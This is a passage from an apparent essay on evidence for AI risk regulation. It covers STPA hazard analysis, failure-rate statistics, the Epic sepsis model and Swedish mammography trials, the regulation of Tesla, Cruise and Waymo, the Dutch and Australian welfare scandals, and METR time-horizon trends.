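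System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander. The unsafe control action is the command to disable the thrusters while the lander is in the air, and the cause is misleading feedback from its legs.

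Applied to a sepsis alarm, the method would begin with a loss, such as a patient dying of untreated sepsis. The hazard is a septic patient going untreated while the staff think there is no cause for concern. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how analysts invert each hazard into a constraint, which here would be that staff must learn of likely sepsis in time to treat it. They then take each control action and go through the ways it could be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists these as leaving the action out, taking it when it should not happen, mistiming it, and giving it the wrong duration or content. For the action "alert the nurse", that gives:

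- no alert for a patient who has sepsis;
- an alert for a patient who does not, which takes the nurse away from someone else;
- an alert that arrives after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics;
- an alert that disappears from the screen before the nurse has read it.

The analyst then looks for scenarios that could lead to each item. The software might give no alert because the blood count has not come back and the score is unreliable without it. This leads to a testable requirement that the screen show "no score available", not a low number, until the count arrives. Another scenario involves no fault in the software or the screen, but after seven false alerts in a row, a nurse does not hurry to the eighth alert, which is genuine.

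Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, however, so this is an advocate's account. There is less independent evidence, but it is encouraging. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

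Hazard analysis depends on what the participants know. If no nurse takes part, the scenario of the eighth alert may not occur to anyone. STPA also identifies causes without estimating their probabilities, and even a long list of hazards may be incomplete.

### Estimating likelihood and severity

To rank the hazards, the analyst has to estimate the risk from each one and how uncertain that estimate is. The analyst bases these estimates on test results, records of use and, where these are lacking, expert judgement.

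Severity can be hard to estimate even for a familiar illness. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. To use that figure, a hospital has to find out how long a missed alert delays treatment, and there is no delay if the doctor has already spotted the sepsis. Many organisations then place each hazard in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, which can be no more accurate than the estimates entered in it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend such matrices for comparing risks and deciding which to treat.

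For likelihood, a common situation is a system that has not failed yet. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since an unbroken run of successes would be even less likely at any higher failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

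n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, if an alarm catches 300 septic patients in a row, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the alarm misses fewer than 1 in 100.

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the same rule, the developer of an automated car needs n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car's rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

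Those 275 million miles would show only that the car was no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20 per cent. For a car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they calculated the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer.

| Miles needed to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
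|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20 per cent on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a failure rate from a system's use depends on counting failures. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 of them, whatever the system, and at the fatality rate of human driving, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Developers can therefore measure common harms fairly quickly, but measuring rare ones takes an enormous amount of use. This limits the argument that safety work should start with deployed systems because there is evidence about them. Deployed systems do produce records, but they may not record enough of their worst and rarest failures for a sound estimate until they have been in wide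 use for years.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions. The first is that trials are independent. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so low sun that blinds one may blind all of them on the same evening, which engineers call a common mode failure. A million miles then provide much less information than they seem to. The second is that the system does not change. A software update strictly makes it a different product, so the developer must justify still counting the miles driven before the update. The third is that the environment is stable. Roads and traffic change, and so does the standard of comparison. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

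Risk estimates based on the reliability of parts can be wrong too. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish a car's safety before its release. They suggest adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

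### Writing the safety case

The safety case brings the earlier results together. For a sepsis alarm, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults on the general wards of one named hospital. Narrower claims would sit below that, each with its own evidence. One might be that the alarm misses no more than an agreed share of cases, supported by a test on the hospital's own patients. Another might be that nurses respond to an alert within fifteen minutes, supported by timed observation. The hospital or a regulator reads the case and decides whether the system may be used.

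McDermid and colleagues write that in many industries, developers begin the safety case early and revise it throughout the system's life. Developers do much of the analysis because they can see the design. Outsiders check that analysis, and they generally have to be more independent when the system could do more harm. This division of labour matters a great deal to a regulator with sixty staff, because reviewing a safety case takes far fewer people than producing one.

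A well-argued safety case can still miss the main danger. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that a high level of assurance requires a systematic search for hazards, because without one nobody can be confident that the case covers all the significant hazards. A safety case can also focus too narrowly on the model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that arguments about a model's properties, such as its robustness, help to show that the AI function is safe but do not fully address how clinicians use it. Some analysts therefore start from the treatment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, studied a program that recommends treatment for sepsis and defined four clinical hazards in resuscitating septic patients.

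### Monitoring, incident reports and correction

Once the system is running, staff compare its results with the safety case. They use its alerts, the patients' later diagnoses and any changes in the mix of patients to update the failure rates.

Measuring a deployed system's risks is difficult because the system affects the data used to judge it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens with sepsis. Its definition, like others that a computer can apply to patient records, counts someone as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. If nobody recognises and treats a patient's sepsis, that patient does not count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier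 ones after the hospitals switched to a new model, which suggests that the first effect was small in their study, but unrecognised cases still go uncounted.

Incident reports can reveal failures that routine figures miss. Staff, patients or developers describe what went wrong, and other hospitals can learn from their reports. But people have to notice a failure before they can report it, and an alarm that fails to sound is easier to miss than a crash of an automated car. Even visible events go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported crashes would raise the American crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Reports also give only the number of failures, so to calculate a rate, analysts need separate data on how much people used the system.

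Correcting a fault restarts the cycle of identifying and measuring risks, because the repair changes the system and may create new hazards. Kalra and Paddock want regulators to plan for this by using pilot studies to gather knowledge, holding reviews on a fixed schedule and changing the safety requirements as they learn.

### How testing missed the faults in Epic's sepsis alarm

Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's sepsis alarm, first released in 2018, before anyone outside the company had tested it widely. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The software calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published totals break down as follows.

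| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm detected 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It gave an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis (the alarm's positive predictive value), so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Just over 5 per cent of patients without an alert had sepsis, not much lower than the rate of nearly 7 per cent among all patients. Only 183 of the 843 patients it detected had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm could have improved treatment for at most 7 per cent of those with sepsis.

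Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76 to 83 per cent, but the Michigan researchers found 63 per cent. This standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Singh explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and discarded scores that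 came after a clinician had acted.

A larger test of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so the margin of error from chance was tiny. But the company measured the wrong thing, because of a mistake made at the start in deciding what would count as a case and when a case began.

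Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more septic patients, and the alarm was already missing two thirds of them. Singh said the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse the company of analytical error.

Results elsewhere varied, though many were also poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUC of 65 per cent. Almost all of the variation between sites was not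 due to chance. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 82 to 92 per cent, in line with the 83 to 86 per cent Epic had reported for this version, and it performed better than the first version at every site. After outside testing exposed a fault in the first version, Epic corrected it, and the company's own figures became more trustworthy.

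The second version still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of septic patients, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The study does not establish whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

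A model's measured performance can depend on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 86 per cent when the model is evaluated once per patient, but only 62 per cent when every score is evaluated separately. The second figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest alert.

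### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden avoided several of these problems with a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. Because of the random assignment, differences between the two groups of women could not easily explain a difference in results.

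The study's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Screening either missed these cancers or they appeared soon afterwards. They are counted even if a radiologist agreed too readily with the software, because doctors find them later and by other means. The sepsis studies have no equally independent check, since they depend on what clinicians ordered.

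| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises that analysis and reports a 44 per cent cut in the number of readings. Sensitivity can be calculated from the first two rows as 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 per cent.

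The evidence that AI found more cancers is strong, but it is less certain that AI reduced interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a fall of 12 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did. As with cars, the events are rare. Each group contained about 53,000 women but had fewer than 100 interval cancers, so its rate is known only to within roughly 20 per cent.

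The findings apply most directly to programmes like Sweden's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial with a second study, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study, in which a single radiologist read each image. All three were favourable to AI, but the review advises against using their combined result because the studies addressed different questions.

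The first women joined the trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all of them had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and the full results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months after enrolment began. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, provided useful evidence sooner. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the result was enough to show that detection had not declined. Many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI-supported screening before the final results came out.

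## The record in driving automation and welfare decisions

Governments have seldom had evidence like the Swedish mammography trial to guide them. In driving automation and welfare administration, officials learned mainly from systems that were already hurting people. Both histories now cover about a decade, which is long enough to see what governments learned, how quickly they acted, and whether the lessons later helped them with general-purpose models.

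### Driver assistance in the United States

Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises, in October 2015 (Fortune, 2016). On 20 January 2016, Gao Yaning, aged 23, died in Hebei, China, when his Tesla ran into the back of a road-sweeping vehicle. The death became widely known only in September, when Gao's father went public with a lawsuit (Jalopnik, *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot*). Tesla took two years to confirm that Autopilot had been on (CGTN, *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver*).

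Missy Cummings, an engineer who draws lessons about chatbots from self-driving cars, testified to a US Senate committee eight weeks after Gao's death. In *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), she supported research on self-driving cars but called them "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". She said they had trouble with rain and with a traffic officer's gestures, and that a $60 laser could make them detect objects that were not there. Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, a distance that New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. Cummings wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to lead a programme to test the cars in extreme conditions, and wanted companies to disclose how they tested. But she doubted that NHTSA could do it, because the government had too few people who understood such systems.

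Less than eight weeks later, on 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, went under a truck's trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, adopted its report in September 2017. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* blames the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also lists Autopilot's design as a contributing fault because it let Brown stop watching the road for long periods. In March 2019 another Tesla with partial automation hit a truck and trailer at Delray Beach, also in Florida, killing one person, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

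Systematic national data collection began in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that the agency had previously learned of such crashes late and unevenly. The order was also the first binding federal response, but it required only reporting and did not change how any car behaved. Tesla made such a change in December 2023, when it recalled every American car with Autopilot and updated the software wirelessly. According to testimony that a member of the public gave to the Oregon Legislature, NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked.

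The Autopilot recall came more than eight years after the system's launch and six years after the NTSB identified the design fault. For most of that time, the government's lack of authority or willingness to act was a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about what was wrong.

### Robotaxis

California moved much faster against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judge that the dragging probably added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The company had left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million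 penalty for breaking the reporting order. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The state could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas Tesla needed no such permit to sell Autopilot. Without the reporting order, NHTSA would have had no reporting requirement to enforce against Cruise.

The order has been less useful for measuring safety. Companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars travel, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, used that mileage to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

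The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded cases such as crashes off public roads or with a person driving, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They needed this step because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Only 22 per cent of the incidents met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

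Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's rate of crashes causing injury was 81 per cent lower overall.

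In its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about three instead of 58. The two analyses are not fully independent, since both use federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage. Both also leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people can be hurt. Even so, a reduction this large is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence does not cover other robotaxis, or driver assistance in private cars, where a human has to supervise and can get bored.

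Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable because researchers cannot keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. The IIHS wants a national system that records mileage, but NHTSA refused in May 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says the crash-reporting order is meant to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and that investigators can request mileage when they need it. The agency expects about 3,700 crash reports a year involving driver-assistance systems and about 5,400 involving self-driving systems. Five years of reports have helped it choose what to investigate, but it still has no crash rate for most of the industry.

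Rules on the cars themselves were still unfinished in December 2026. In July the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). NHTSA has proposed changing six safety standards that assume a human driver but had not issued final versions by 3 December, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). The agency was also asking why Tesla had certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without applying for an exemption. NHTSA's first standard to test how well a car drives itself is still in development, with pilot tests at intersections. Cummings had asked the agency to lead such testing more than ten years earlier.

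### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings joined NHTSA as a senior safety adviser in late 2021. In 2023 she drew five lessons from that work in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum. In the slides for a talk, *Deploying AI*, she extends them to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", because self-driving cars and chatbots both make statistical guesses, cars about the next steering input and chatbots about the next word. Some of the lessons apply more widely than others.

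1. *Human errors in operation give way to human errors in coding.* Removing the driver moves mistakes to an earlier stage, where they are harder to find. This applies to any software that takes over a decision, whether or not it uses AI.
2. *AI failures are hard to predict.* Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for no visible reason, and NHTSA had received 758 complaints of this about two Tesla models by May 2022. Sudden braking is a problem for vehicles, but unpredictable failure is common to systems that learn from data. One of Cummings's supporting figures has not held up for Waymo. She wrote that other vehicles ran into the back of self-driving cars about twice as often as human-driven ones, whereas Teoh and colleagues found that this happened to Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often.
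3. *Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgement under uncertainty.* A Cruise car turning left in June 2022 wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, stopped in the middle of the intersection, and was hit. Cummings claimed that language models had the same weakness and could not tell whether their estimates were good enough. That was meant as a general lesson, but it is the one that progress has damaged most. Waymo's results show that a system can lack human judgement, if it does, and still crash far less than people.
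4. *Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it.* In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The world changes after training, and the same problem affects a sepsis alarm when a hospital's patients change.
5. *AI affects the larger system around it.* A robotaxi that stops when confused may protect its passengers while blocking a fire engine. This was still happening in July 2026, when the US Department of Transportation told developers to fix it, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The need to study the surroundings is general. The particular hazard belongs to vehicles, because a chatbot that stops answering does not block a street.

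The first, second and fourth lessons describe AI or software in general, the fifth is a general principle with evidence specific to cars, and the third was overstated. None depends on having studied cars. For example, engineers could have learned from hospital software about changing data.

Cummings's main complaint in 2023 was one she had already made in 2016, that regulators lacked people with the technical skill to oversee AI. This counts against the argument that governments become competent by practising on today's systems. NHTSA had seven years of practice between the two complaints and hired Cummings during that time, but experience alone had not solved the staffing problem. She wanted better pay, government staff in university laboratories and scholarships for people who agreed to work for the state. She opposed banning or even pausing AI.

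### The cost of delay

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that American caution about driverless cars led to preventable deaths. Two bills in Congress in 2017 would have set up a federal framework for the cars and overridden some state rules, but both failed after safety campaigners, unions and trial lawyers opposed them. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer think earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have prevented many of these deaths, though they do not blame all of them on the bills' opponents.

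The size of that loss depends on how many miles the cars would have driven. If, for illustration, they had covered 1 per cent of American mileage in those years and cut deaths by 80 per cent, they would have saved about 2,200 lives, though 1 per cent is generous for the early years. Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, so unready technology was at least part of the obstacle then. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The data that now favour Waymo did not exist when Congress considered the bills, and they are weak evidence of what less careful companies would have done with the same freedom.

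Delay is becoming more harmful, though, because once a robotaxi has a much better record than human drivers, each year that a rule keeps it off the road leads to more injuries. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Better data would help both sides, because a regulator that knew every operator's mileage could let the safe operators expand and hold back the others.

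### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past cases to score applications, and staff inspected the highest-scoring ones. In a separate operation in 2014, officials who suspected fraud at one childcare agency stopped benefits for about 300 families using that agency. Parents who lacked documents for a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

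In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published an investigation of 232 of these parents and found that the tax authority had treated them far too harshly. The courts kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, changed its position. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the risk model's use of Dutch citizenship as an indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

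*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed to protect basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 and was still compensating them. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that such a scandal could happen again.

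### Robodebt

Australia's scheme was simpler. Welfare payments there depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual totals. From 2015 the government estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their annual earnings by 26, and in 2016 it automated the process and removed most of the human checking. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had declared, they had to prove that they had not been overpaid.

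Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student correctly declares no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000. The method is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, and many welfare recipients have irregular work.

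By January 2017 recipients were publicly disputing false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme that April. That same year, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed the rulings nor applied them to other people. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

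The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging had no proper legal basis. Officials went ahead anyway, and later misled the Ombudsman. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

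### AI or the institutions that use it

Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. It did not learn from data or make predictions, so under the usual definitions it was not AI. Its harms are evidence about a government that ignored legal advice, made citizens disprove its claims and treated each lost appeal as an isolated case, rather than about the dangers of narrow AI. A sophisticated model in the same department could have done similar damage.

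The Dutch case did involve a learned model, which did harm by directing inspections at people partly because they were foreign. But officials chose the 300 families because they suspected their childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing rule made even a small mistake ruinous. Without the model, families would have been selected more fairly, but those selected would have been treated the same way. The main lesson of both scandals is therefore about institutions. It applies readily to a welfare office that uses a general-purpose model, but a government could have learned it from older scandals that didn't involve computers.

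| | US driver assistance | Dutch childcare benefit | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | October 2015 | 2013 (risk model) | 2015; automated in 2016 |
| First documented serious harm | January 2016 | 2014 | By January 2017 |
| First systematic data | June 2021 | July 2020 | 2020 (count of refunds) |
| First binding response | June 2021 (reporting); December 2023 (recall) | October 2019 | November 2019 |
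| Latest position | December 2026: no final rule for cars without pedals | 2025: compensation continuing | September 2025: further A$475 million |

In both welfare cases, courts acted before anyone had a reliable count of the victims. A single family's or claimant's case was enough to show that the rule was wrong, because the courts were deciding whether the state had acted lawfully, not how often it had made mistakes. This limits the argument from knowledge. Sound estimates matter when a regulator decides whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver, but a government can stop an unlawful practice without them.

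### Whether governments reused what they learned

NHTSA's crash-reporting powers come from a law on motor vehicles, which covers driving software as vehicle equipment. The agency therefore can't send its crash-reporting order to a chatbot developer. Neither its 2026 notice nor its page on the order mentions using the reporting scheme for general-purpose models. Cummings has applied ideas from driving automation to such models in her talks and articles, but that is advice and doesn't show that an agency has used NHTSA's data, staff or methods to govern them.

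Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. A 2024 change to the Privacy Act requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. This duty would cover a general-purpose model used in this way. But the change came out of a wider review of privacy law, so Robodebt was at most one of its causes.

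The Netherlands offers the clearest documented case of oversight built for narrow systems being reused for general-purpose ones. After the benefits scandal, the government made the Data Protection Authority, which had investigated the tax authority's risk model, responsible for coordinating the supervision of algorithms. The new department started work in January 2023 and soon took on general-purpose systems as well. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the authority tested four chatbots as sources of voting advice, found them unreliable and biased, and warned voters not to use them that way. The test drew little on the earlier investigation. The authority gave the chatbots profiles of imaginary voters and recorded which parties they recommended, which a regulator with no experience of welfare scoring could also have done.

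## The objection that this is too slow

The American government began collecting crash reports more than five years after Tesla introduced Autopilot. Delays like this lead to an objection to the deployed-first view, which runs in four steps:

1. Characterising the risk of a deployed system takes years.
2. The abilities of the strongest models change in months.
3. Some of the harm those models could do would be impossible to undo.
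4. A government that finishes characterising the risks of today's systems before it governs stronger ones will therefore govern them too late.

The record supports the first step, at least for rare harms and for questions that need a controlled trial. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, took four years and nine months from first enrolment to full results. The conclusion applies to anyone who accepts the prerequisite claim or reads the priority claim so strictly that work on stronger models cannot start until the safety work on narrow systems is done. It does not apply to someone who only wants most of the sixty staff to work in hospitals this year.

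### How fast the abilities of AI models change

The usual evidence for the second step comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a two-year study would span about 6.7 doublings (24 / 3.6), and the newest models at the end could do tasks about 100 times (2^6.7) as long as those at the start could.

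In November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or about sixteen months of full-time work.

The longer-term trend is slower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, which may have shortened to four months in 2024.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length over two years | Time to grow tenfold |
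|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100 times | 12 months |
| 4 months | 6.0 | 64 times | 13 months |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 23 months |

These figures assume that the trend will continue, but growth has already been rapid. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours twenty months later, although METR measured the later figure on a new set of harder tasks.

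### What task length does not measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work without supervision. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, so an experienced employee might need less time. Most of the tasks are also self-contained and have results that a program can check, unlike most paid work.

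Success half the time is a low standard. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that some jobs are not worth automating until AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

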